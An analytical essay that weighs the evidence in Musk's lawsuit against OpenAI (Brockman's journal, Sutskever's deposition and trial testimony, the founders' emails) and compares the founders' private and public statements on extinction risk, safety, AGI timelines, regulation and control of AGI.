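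In another passage from the same day, which is worse for him, Brockman wrote that he couldn't see them turning OpenAI into a for-profit without a nasty fight. He expected Musk to say, "correctly", that they had been dishonest with him about still wanting to do it, "just without him". OpenAI says Musk knew they preferred a for-profit. That may be true, but Brockman was writing about wanting a for-profit without Musk. He also wrote that day that "the true answer is that we want him out", and by his own account they weren't being open with Musk about that.

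In September, Altman wrote to Musk that he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Less than seven weeks later, according to Brockman's notes, he told Brockman and Sutskever that if they weren't going to be happy with it, "let's figure out the b-corp". He said that his own views were weakly held and mattered little next to making the two of them happy. He may have been flexible about structure and keen to keep two key colleagues. He may also have been telling each person what they wanted to hear, which is close to what Sutskever accused him of years later.

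### "Morally bankrupt"

After the meeting, Brockman had what he called another realization, that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from" Musk and "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert it without him. Musk's lawyers quoted this but left out the next words, "and he's really not an idiot". The omitted words don't make Brockman look better, because they suggest he was also thinking about whether Musk would notice.

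Still, Brockman hadn't done what he was condemning. OpenAI quotes another line from the entry, in which he recorded Sutskever's view that "we morally should not be kicking elon out". The founders didn't remove Musk, who left in February 2018. But Brockman was still considering a for-profit. Days after the meeting, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that maybe they should "flip to a for profit". OpenAI's post doesn't include that passage.

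Whether he later did what he had condemned depends on what Musk knew. On 11 February 2018, Zilis told Musk that the others weren't sure whether to stay a nonprofit or raise money by selling equity. In August, Altman sent Musk a term sheet for the capped-profit company, and Musk didn't reply. Anyone who read those messages would have had little reason to be surprised by a for-profit arm.

Musk could have been surprised by the size of the for-profit venture. In March 2019 Altman told him that investors understood they "should never expect a profit", although OpenAI's own witness later put the total cap on profits above $250 billion. The judge found no evidence that Altman told Musk the details of the cap, or that the nonprofit had moved substantially all its intellectual property into the new company. In March 2018, when Altman described a commercial venture to Microsoft, its chief technology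 officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether the big donors knew about it. He couldn't imagine that they had paid to gather the talent so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

### How the judge used the journal

Gonzalez Rogers quoted the journal when she refused OpenAI's request for summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. At that stage, she had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk, the opposing party, and decide only whether there was a real dispute for a jury to settle. She held that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive" Musk about keeping the nonprofit.

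Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, told Bloomberg Government that the ruling confirmed substantial evidence of "knowingly false assurances". That overstates the ruling, because the judge had only declined to rule out that reading. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI lawsuits, described the ruling more accurately, noting that other readings of the journal might be innocuous. The judge had also been cautious about the founders' emails. In March 2025 she called some of them "highly suggestive" but said that whether a charitable trust existed was still a toss-up, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

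Her analysis of the journal concerned the fraud claim. Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, so the jury never had to decide whether Brockman meant to deceive him. Even a finding of deceit would have covered only part of the money, because Musk had given most of his roughly $38 million by November 2017. After he left the board, he gave just under $10 million more, for office rent. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Roytburg that without an explicit promise never to create a for-profit subsidiary, "it's hard to see how he was defrauded".

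### Sutskever under oath

Sutskever's testimony helped and hurt both sides of the lawsuit. Musk's lawyers questioned him under oath in a pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025, and he testified before the jury on 11 May 2026.

His testimony about 2017 mostly supported OpenAI. He told the jury that the founders had agreed that a for-profit was the way forward because a computer on the scale of the human brain would cost "a lot of dollars". He said donations had brought only "reasonable success", and he compared the effect of more computing power to "the difference between an ant and a cat". According to WIRED, his testimony also supported OpenAI's claim that Musk had never negotiated any special promises in return for his donations.

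In 2023 Sutskever sent three of OpenAI's directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he thought the board should dismiss Altman and had been considering it for at least a year, but had waited until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". He didn't show Altman the memo because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that at the trial he confirmed the accusation and said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal".

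Ilya Sutskever's memo about Altman looks weaker since OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about it. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever had written that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, but his source was Murati, who was passing on what another executive had told her. He hadn't checked with that executive or with several other people he named. Asked why, he said, "It didn't occur to me," and added that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

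One first-hand accusation came from Sutskever, who said that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. Ortutay and O'Brien report that Altman rejected the accusations and told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Bret Taylor, who now chairs OpenAI's board, testified that Altman had been forthright with the directors.

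Sutskever's 2023 memo doesn't prove that the doubts of 2017 were right. In 2017 he and Brockman complained that they couldn't make out Altman's goals, whereas the memo accused Altman of lying. Sutskever was also behind both complaints, so they aren't independent. Brockman reached the opposite conclusion and sided with Altman in 2023, and Sutskever had written a memo criticizing Brockman as well.

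Sutskever had reasons both to criticize OpenAI and to defend it. He was estranged from Altman and Brockman and ran a competing company, but he also held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His criticism of Altman is more credible because it could have lowered the value of his shares. What he said in OpenAI's favor should be treated with some caution because he had a financial interest in the company.

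In the deposition he was also gloomy about who would end up running AGI. He said it would most likely be someone very good at handling power, and that the choice would be "a lot like choosing between different politicians". He thought a saint would find it very hard to get the job. In 2017 he had asked Altman about his political goals as though they might be a problem.

### How far to trust the documents

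Most of this evidence became public through lawyers trying to win a case, and both sides' excerpts have omissions. Musk's filing quoted him as insisting that OpenAI remain an "essentially" philanthropic endeavor. In the full call notes, he asked how to move from a nonprofit to something philanthropic that was also a "B-corp or C-corp or something". OpenAI's longer extract from the journal also has a gap, just after the line about not being honest with Musk.

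Even the judge's order needs checking against the original emails. The judge repeated the shortened "philanthropic endeavor" quotation. She treated the statement that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure" as his assurance to Musk, but Zilis wrote those words in an email to Musk, reporting what Brockman and Sutskever had told her. The judge also attributed to Musk the proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla as its "cash cow", but Karpathy wrote it and Musk endorsed it when he forwarded the email.

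OpenAI's copies and the court's differ only slightly. For example, Brockman's "don't wanna" in OpenAI's version is "don't want to" in the court's. Press reports contain more serious errors. Brockman wrote that it was "not super clear" how they would get to a for-profit, but Tom's Hardware dropped the "not", which made him seem to have a plan. PC Gamer attributes to Altman a note containing the line "Being the Kings of AI is not so bad", but the note is undated and its author is unclear, so it is weak evidence about anyone.

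Redactions hide some important details in the emails. In December 2018, for example, Musk wrote that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of someone whose name lawyers later redacted.

The founders also kept some subjects out of writing. That same month Altman offered to discuss fundraising and hardware with Musk the next time Musk was at OpenAI's office, but said he "would prefer not to put either of those in email". This may have been ordinary caution about commercial secrets, but it means that a subject's absence from the emails doesn't show that the founders never discussed it. Some of the messages were also planned. When Musk complained about OpenAI's valuation in 2022, Altman asked Zilis how to respond, and she advised him not to text back immediately.

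Testimony fills some of the gaps, but the witnesses were recalling conversations from almost nine years earlier, with billions of dollars at stake. Their statements could also be true but misleading. Musk complained in 2017 that he was providing 70 percent of the cash, while Altman testified, according to California Insider, that Musk gave only 28 percent of the nonprofit's funding from 2015 to 2020. Both figures may be right, because Altman's includes the years after Musk stopped his regular donations.

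The private notes and emails from 2017 deserve more weight than the testimony, especially where the writer admits something against his own interest. Brockman, for example, wrote his journal without expecting Musk's lawyers to read it.

### Sincere, selfish or both

PC Gamer's Rich Stanton, who openly dislikes Musk, thought after reading the exhibits that Musk had been sincere about the nonprofit in its early years and had a point about what followed. He thought the other founders had a strong case only on Musk's demand for control. Musk's behaviour in 2017 somewhat supports the idea that he believed he was acting in good faith. By OpenAI's account, he asked the other founders to check references with people who had worked closely with him. One of them said that Musk's Mars project had also begun as philanthropy and become a business, and that he tended to vilify people who quit.

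The lawyers gave simpler explanations, both quoted in the WIRED report *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*. After Brockman's testimony, OpenAI's lawyer Savitt told reporters that Brockman had admired Musk until he saw how absolute Musk's desire for control was. Musk's lawyer Toberoff said the real issue was why Brockman had cared about sharing control, and pointed to his desire for wealth. The two explanations are compatible, since Brockman could have been right about Musk and also have wanted $1 billion.

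Some early readers of the emails thought the founders themselves couldn't separate the two motives. They believed the founders did care what happened to humanity, but that each was too ready to believe humanity needed him in charge. An ambitious person who thinks AGI is the most important project in the world will easily find reasons to distrust whoever else is leading it. That would explain why the founders, in the published emails, gave so little thought to joining another laboratory and improving it. The weakness of this view is that it can explain almost anything a founder did, noble or selfish.

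Sutskever and Brockman provide the clearest evidence of self-interest affecting the founders' judgment, because they described it in themselves. They believed that one person's control of AGI would be a disaster, yet they nearly accepted it because their own shares were good enough, and they noticed this only the day before they wrote. Musk made no comparable admission in the published emails, but he repeatedly concluded that the mission required an arrangement with him in charge, first in the new company and then at Tesla. Altman's motives are harder to judge, because the others questioned them in writing and he did not answer in writing.

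## Extinction, safety and timelines in private and in public

While the founders argued in private, they also gave speeches and interviews, testified to Congress and wrote a charter for OpenAI. The table pairs the closest private and public statements by the same person on several subjects. "Weaker" means the public version was less alarming or less definite.

| Subject | Who | In private | In public | Public version |
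|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Brockman | "everyone dies" (January 2018) | AGI could "cause rapid change" (June 2018) | Weaker |
| Extinction | Sutskever | A mission to "minimize ex risk" (September 2017) | AGI could do harm as a badly run company does (March 2019) | Weaker |
| Racing to AGI | Brockman | OpenAI won't "destroy the world" in a race (January 2018) | OpenAI refuses "a race to the bottom on safety" (June 2018) | Same |
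| Solving safety | Brockman | On course within three years (January 2018) | "no one knows for sure" how hard it is (June 2018) | Less confident |
| Date of AGI | Sutskever | As early as 2023 to 2025 (July 2017) | Perhaps in his lifetime (March 2019) | Weaker |
| Date of AGI | Brockman | Possible in ten years or less (January 2018) | "we can't rule it out" (June 2018) | Date missing |
| Regulation | Altman | A letter on it should wait (June 2015) | Governments should regulate (early 2015) | Stronger |
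| Regulation | Musk | Agrees that the letter should wait (June 2015) | Regulate before it's "too late" (July 2017) | Stronger |
| One person in control | Musk | Wants "initial control" himself (September 2017) | Warns of an "immortal dictator" (April 2018) | Stronger |

### Extinction

The published emails contain very little about human extinction. The subject came up on a September 2017 call about the planned for-profit, when Sutskever was looking for a way to bind the new company to OpenAI's purpose. According to the notes that OpenAI published in January 2026, he suggested that the company's mission could be to "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". "Ex risk" is existential risk, and a "friendly" AGI is one that acts in humanity's interests.

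The suggestion assumes that somebody else would otherwise build a more dangerous AGI, as Altman had argued in May 2015. If nobody would, building AGI doesn't reduce the risk. Sutskever's wording also covers his other fear, a permanent dictatorship, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Musk liked the idea of a company bound to a mission but didn't discuss what the mission should be.

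Brockman replied on 31 January 2018 to Musk's warning that OpenAI was heading for certain failure. He wrote that OpenAI should put increasing effort into safety because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." OpenAI released the email in December 2024.

Brockman put this under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's "biggest tool". Musk had told him on the September call that it was "absolutely vital" not to lose the moral high ground. Brockman was therefore partly repeating Musk's language to him while Musk was threatening to leave, which makes the email weaker evidence of what Brockman believed than a journal entry would be. Still, the reason he gave for safety work has nothing to do with OpenAI's reputation.

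Altman had already said far more in public. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post of February 2015, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He published it three months before he pitched the laboratory to Musk. His argument was roughly this:

1. A machine doesn't have to be evil to kill everyone. It only has to pursue some goal without caring about people.
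2. Most goals, followed far enough, could make use of resources that people are using.
3. Programs often achieve their goals in ways their makers didn't predict.
4. A program that improves itself could progress slowly at first and then very fast, leaving people little time to react.

He compared the machine's attitude toward us to our attitude toward bacteria when we wash our hands. He thought survival "may not be possible", and in the second part of the essay he wrote that a good outcome was not "the default case".

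Musk had been just as direct, comparing AI in 2014 to "summoning the demon", a remark recalled in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. When OpenAI launched, Nonprofit Quarterly (2015) noted that he had said AI might be the "biggest existential threat to mankind". In their private emails, the founders write nothing as frightening as Altman's essay and never explain how AI might kill people.

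OpenAI's own documents were much milder, and neither the launch announcement nor the Charter mentions extinction. In the announcement, published in December 2015, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that it was "hard to imagine" how much human-level AI could "damage society" if people built or used it incorrectly. The OpenAI Charter of April 2018 commits the company to avoiding uses of AGI that "harm humanity". Altman sent a draft to Musk, who had left the board, a week before publication, and Musk replied "Sounds fine".

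The contrast is sharpest in Brockman's case. On 26 June 2018, less than five months after the "everyone dies" email, he testified at a hearing on AGI before two subcommittees of the House of Representatives. In his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he said the core danger was rapid change, which could leave people in "an undesirable environment" before they noticed where they were heading. His example of a machine blindly pursuing a badly chosen goal was Bear Stearns, an investment bank that collapsed in 2008.

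Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, then mentioned the "doomsday-like comparisons" people were making and asked how far the worst case was a real concern. According to the U.S. House transcript, Brockman compared AGI to the internet in the late 1950s, whose builders forgot about security and left others to spend decades fixing it. He listed three dangers: malicious users, technology that "wasn't built in a safe way", and owners or values that people weren't happy with. He called them all "real risks", but did not say that any of them might kill everyone.

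The setting partly explains this. Brockman was sharing a few minutes with two other witnesses. Timothy Persons of the Government Accountability Office, which conducts audits for Congress and advises it, warned against a "science-fiction-type narrative". The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said her own doomsday scenario was a lack of diversity among the people who build AI. Brockman was the witness most worried about AGI, but when a congressman asked him directly about the worst case, he gave a weaker answer than he had given Musk.

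The public account of the risks did not get stronger with time. In March 2019, Brockman and Sutskever described AGI in *The OpenAI Mission* as "a hyper-effective company" with correspondingly large risks. Their examples of harmful companies were loggers who cut down rainforests, cigarette makers who get children smoking, and Ponzi schemes. These all harm people on a large scale, but none could cause human extinction. In September 2017, Sutskever had been willing to make addressing existential risk the company's whole purpose.

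### What Brockman promised on safety

In the January 2018 email, Brockman accused other institutions of treating safety as a fig leaf. He also said that OpenAI would not join a race that risked destroying the world and that it was on course to solve the safety problem.

The phrase "fig leaf" apparently came from Musk, since Brockman referred to "the fig leaf you've noted in other institutions". Brockman didn't name the institutions. DeepMind is an obvious candidate because Musk worried about it so much, but he may have meant others. In public, Brockman accused no one. He told Congress that OpenAI had worked with DeepMind on systems that learn what people want from human trainers' preferences, a method later important in making ChatGPT. If the phrase referred to DeepMind, their joint work suggests the accusation was unfair.

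His refusal to race reached the public almost unchanged. In the email he wrote that OpenAI should communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, because it was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". The Cold War slogan meant that living under communism was better than dying in a nuclear war, and he used it to mean that OpenAI should let someone else win rather than run a race that might kill everybody.

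About ten weeks later, OpenAI turned this outlook into a promise in its new Charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered on 10 April. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years. This went further than the email, in which Brockman had told Musk only what OpenAI was unwilling to do.

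However, OpenAI would decide which projects were value-aligned. DeepMind was the rival most likely to come close to AGI, and Sutskever and Brockman had written in private that Hassabis might create a dictatorship. If they still believed that, they had an excuse not to help him. OpenAI has since moved away from the promise. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* (2026), its new principles reverse the Charter's approach to competition with other laboratories.

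The third claim is the hardest to defend. Brockman wrote that he and his colleagues believed OpenAI alone was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. He gave no evidence or method. In June he told Congress that some people thought making AGI safe would be easy and others thought it would be "unimaginably difficult", but that "no one knows for sure".

Someone who really thinks his team will have the broad solution in three years must have largely ruled out that the problem is "unimaginably difficult", although a more general optimism is compatible with admitting that nobody knows how hard it is. Either Brockman overstated his confidence to Musk or he understated it to Congress. The first seems likelier, because he was trying to persuade a major donor that the company was worth staying for. His public statement was also better supported than his private one.

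OpenAI's record on a much smaller safety problem should have made him more careful. Adversarial examples are inputs, such as slightly altered pictures, that make an AI system see something that isn't there. On 12 July 2017, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI would "completely solve" them by the end of August. Eight days later, he reported that OpenAI had released a new adversarial example that fooled a camera from every angle. Nearly a year after Sutskever set that deadline, Brockman described the same problem to Congress. He said that someone could confuse a self-driving car by sticking a printed patch on a stop sign, a problem "we're going to have to solve".

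The three years ended in January 2021 without a solution. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, that aimed to solve the central problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years.

OpenAI also gave safety more prominence in public than the founders did in most of their emails. Brockman told Congress that OpenAI had three arms, for capabilities, safety and policy, and that all three were "crucial". But in July 2017, Sutskever's list of what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI" consisted of the best results each year, more GPUs, more staff and an overwhelming advantage in hardware, with no mention of safety research. Brockman's plan of January 2018 made safety research one of the software team's three jobs, alongside algorithms and public demonstrations.

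Some of this is because Sutskever was explaining to a donor why OpenAI needed money, and computers cost more than safety researchers did. OpenAI had people working on safety throughout. It's more troubling that Sutskever didn't mention any danger when he described the method he hoped would lead to AGI. In June 2017 he called self-play, in which AI agents improve by competing with each other, "magical", because the way to win was to become more intelligent "without bound". Altman had warned in his essay that someone would probably give a program the goal "survive and reproduce". An agent that learns to wrestle in a simulation doesn't have that goal, but a method that rewards outsmarting opponents without limit raises a similar concern.

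### Forecasts of AGI

Sutskever made the most detailed forecasts in the same email of July 2017. He expected four things within three years:

- Robotics would be "completely solved".
- AI would prove a long-standing unproven theorem.
- AI would consistently win programming competitions.
- There would be convincing chatbots, though none would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation.

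He then estimated when AGI could arrive. In as little as four years, a laboratory could put enough computing power into an overnight experiment to have "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", provided it had the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments with that much computing power. This put the earliest AGI between mid-2023 and mid-2025.

The first step had better support than the second. Sutskever based it on an expected tenfold yearly improvement in AI hardware, which other people could check against chip companies' plans. He based the second only on his belief that researchers find the right idea once their computers are fast enough. He wrote that it "will actually happen" in two to four years, although nobody can predict when such a discovery will come.

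In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people "that AGI can really happen in the next ≤10 years". This was a loose forecast, since he was describing what potential donors and investors would accept as possible and gave no probability. By April, Zilis told Musk, the *Dota* program had improved so sharply that people inside OpenAI were worried AGI might come sooner than they had thought.

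In public, the founders avoided giving dates. Altman wrote in 2015 that it was hard to have strong opinions about whether machine intelligence was ten or a hundred years away, though he thought it was "probably still decades away". In the launch announcement, Brockman and Sutskever said only that human-level AI was hard to predict, and OpenAI called the timeline "uncertain" in the Charter. The day before the 2018 hearing, an interviewer asked Brockman how far off human-level intelligence was and whether existing methods could reach it. He replied that the framing of the question "isn't quite right" and began to explain what drives progress, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018).

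At the hearing, he came closer to his private view, telling the committee that AGI might be in reach "sooner than commonly expected". He said that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had been doubling every three and a half months since 2012, and compared this to a phone battery's life growing from one day to 800 years. OpenAI expected the growth to continue for at least five years. During that time, he said, "we're in a fog" and nobody could confidently rule out AGI.

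This was most of Sutskever's private argument, without the date at the end. Doubling every three and a half months means growing about elevenfold in a year, close to the tenfold rate in the July 2017 email, though Sutskever was predicting how fast the hardware would get and Brockman was counting all the computing power in a training run. A careful listener could still have worked out that OpenAI took the possibility of AGI in the 2020s seriously. Dan Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, noticed that Brockman expected AGI much sooner than the Government Accountability Office did and asked him why.

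Brockman was less forthcoming about OpenAI's own forecasting. His main advice to Congress was to measure progress in AI, which would mean relying on "forecasts rather than intuition". OpenAI already had a forecast from its research director, and Brockman could have described it with suitable caveats.

Sutskever's public statement on timelines was weaker still. In *The OpenAI Mission*, he and Brockman wrote that it was hard to know how far away AGI was. A personal note adds that AGI might arrive "on a timescale relevant to my lifetime". The note is evidently Sutskever's, since its author has worked on deep learning for 16 years. He was in his early thirties, so this could mean fifty years. In July 2017 he had told Musk that AGI could be six to eight years away.

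Most of Sutskever's three-year predictions were too early. Nobody had solved robotics by July 2020, and nobody has since. In June 2017 he promised that within six months OpenAI's robotic hand would solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or rotate a pair of Chinese balls. In December 2018, Altman was still telling Musk that demonstrations of all three were planned for the next quarter, and OpenAI showed the hand solving a cube in October 2019. AI systems now win programming competitions and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but they began doing so five or six years after Sutskever's deadline. His most accurate prediction was about chatbots. OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could hold a fairly convincing conversation, in June 2020, and ChatGPT followed in late 2022.

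The earliest dates for AGI also passed without a clear success. In December 2025 Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that the company now had "a shot to succeed at our mission", so he probably didn't think it had already succeeded. But Sutskever had said "in as little as", so he was giving the earliest plausible date rather than the most likely one. Brockman's ten years don't end until January 2028. Both men were too optimistic about details, but they were closer on the overall pace of progress than Altman had been when he wrote of decades.

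### The letter on regulation

Business Insider, citing Musk's amended complaint, reports that Altman and Musk drafted an open letter to the US government in early March 2015, before OpenAI was founded, about the need to regulate AI for safety. In June Altman proposed to Musk that the letter be held back until the laboratory was running, then released with a message along the lines of "now that we are doing this, I've been thinking a lot" about the constraints the world needs. He offered to leave Musk off the list of signatories and expected more people to support the letter once it was out.

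The planned message would have been slightly misleading, because it suggested that starting the laboratory had led Altman to think about regulation, when he had drafted the letter first. The founders don't mention the letter again in the published emails, and OpenAI's launch announcement doesn't mention regulation.

However, the delay didn't keep Altman's views from the public, because he had already published them. He devoted the second part of his essay, reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence*, to the case for regulation. He wanted the US and every other government to:

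- watch for groups that were training a superhuman intelligence, and have companies show regulators periodically what their systems could do;
- require safeguards, such as computers with no network connection, outside reviews of code, and human approval each time a program improved itself;
- require that the first superhuman system do no harm to humanity, look for others like it, and otherwise leave the world alone;
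- pay for research, especially on safety, by groups that complied.

Altman admitted that nobody yet knew how to meet the third requirement. He also thought the US would need a new agency, because the government had "broken all trust with the tech community". These proposals were far more ambitious than anything in the founders' private emails. The delay may still have mattered, because Altman wrote the essay before he had an AI laboratory. Once he had one, people could fairly suspect that any rules he proposed favoured it.

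By June 2018 OpenAI was asking for much less. At the hearing, Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked whether the government should create a specific agency for AI. Brockman said it didn't need to because existing agencies were well suited to the work. He suggested that they set up competitions and measure progress. He also said he didn't think "we have much ability to change the timeline to this technology". Altman had made a similar but stronger claim privately in May 2015, when he wrote to Musk that stopping AI was almost definitely impossible.

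Musk asked for regulation more forcefully than any of the other founders. He spoke to the National Governors Association on 15 July 2017, three days after Sutskever sent him the AGI forecast and two days after he told Brockman that a nonprofit might no longer be the right form for OpenAI. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017) reports that he asked for swift and decisive government oversight. WBUR (2017) quotes him as calling AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization". He said that people wouldn't know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street, and by the time governments reacted it would be too late.

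Musk also told the governors that he had "exposure to the most cutting edge AI", according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*. That was true, and thanks to Sutskever's emails he knew more about OpenAI's plans than almost anyone outside it. In the published emails of that summer, he didn't ask his co-founders how they might slow down or submit to oversight. Six days after the speech, he suggested to them that China's AI plan was another reason to change OpenAI's course. He could consistently want rules for everyone and still want to win until the rules arrived, but the governors heard only that he wanted rules.

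### One person in control

In April 2016, *The New York Times* asked Musk about Mark Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical" and said that the danger seemed "farfetched". Musk drafted a reply and sent it to his chief of staff, Sam Teller. He wrote that a powerful technology is always a double-edged sword, and that the wise course was to make sure AI's power was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". He gave this as the reason "we created OpenAI".

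Seventeen months later, Musk asked for four of the seven board seats in the company that would develop OpenAI's technology. In April 2018, after leaving the board, he warned in the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* that a company or small group with a godlike superintelligence could take over the world. He said that a human dictator eventually dies but an AI would not, so people might end up with an "immortal dictator".

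Musk combined two dangers in the film. One was a person controlling an obedient AGI, which Sutskever and Brockman had warned him about. The other was the AI itself as an "immortal dictator". Distributing the technology might help against both, but the second danger doesn't depend on who sits on a company's board. Musk could therefore believe his own warning and still think that he should be in charge of OpenAI.

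His reply to the newspaper is harder to reconcile with his bargaining, because he objected in it to control by "any one company or person". The reply was consistent with what he had told the others, which was that his control would be brief and that he didn't want to control the final AGI. But the terms he asked for set no date for his control to end.

Two of the other founders also did not tell the public in 2017 that they thought they had nearly created a path to a dictatorship. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", which is a general and much milder version of their message to Musk. In June 2018 Brockman told Congress that one of the dangers was "who owns it and the values that it's given", and that such questions should not be "in the hands solely of people like me". He spoke as though the question were still hypothetical, although he had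 argued over it with Musk nine months earlier.

Brockman had practical reasons for not mentioning the quarrel. The negotiation was private, OpenAI still hoped for Musk's money and goodwill, and publicly accusing him could have badly damaged the laboratory. But the quarrel was also the best real example available of how one person could gain control over AGI through ordinary business methods. Legislators thinking about ownership would have learned more from it than from a comparison with the early internet.

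### Whether the founders hid the danger

A critic could make a fairly strong case that OpenAI concealed its leaders' views. It left extinction out of its launch announcement, its Charter and its testimony to Congress, although its leaders talked about the end of the world in private. Brockman also told potential donors that AGI could arrive within ten years, but told Congress that nobody knew when it would arrive.

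The founders may have left extinction out of their launch announcement to attract researchers. When Brockman sent Musk the draft in November 2015, he wrote that he didn't want to "pull any punches" and would be comfortable with a stronger message. But he thought the message most needed to appeal to "the research community (or at least the subset we want to hire)". Altman had written that year that most people in the field felt superhuman AI was many years away. A laboratory that launched with a warning that their work might kill everyone could have struggled to recruit them. Musk wanted to write more for the general public, but his reason was that it would help to have people "root for us to succeed".

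The charge of concealment mostly fails on extinction, though, because both of OpenAI's co-chairs, Altman and Musk, had warned about it publicly before the laboratory existed. Musk repeated the warning to a meeting of governors while the founders were planning their company. Few executives in the industry were talking like this, and Zuckerberg was telling audiences that the fear was far-fetched. The public statements by Altman and Musk that were available in 2015 were more alarming than their private emails. A fairer criticism is that OpenAI's official documents were more cautious than its founders, so a reader who relied only on those documents would have underestimated how worried the founders were.

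The charge is stronger on dates. "AGI can really happen" within ten years and "we can't rule it out" are both statements about what is possible, so Brockman didn't contradict himself. But a legislator deciding whether to act would have treated them very differently, and Sutskever's forecast was more specific than either. The founders had some good reasons for caution: the forecasts were uncertain, most of those that can now be checked were too early, and a public prediction of AGI by 2025 would have sounded like advertising. It might also have encouraged competitors to hurry. These are reasons to present a forecast carefully, and OpenAI was already willing to discuss short timelines with potential funders.
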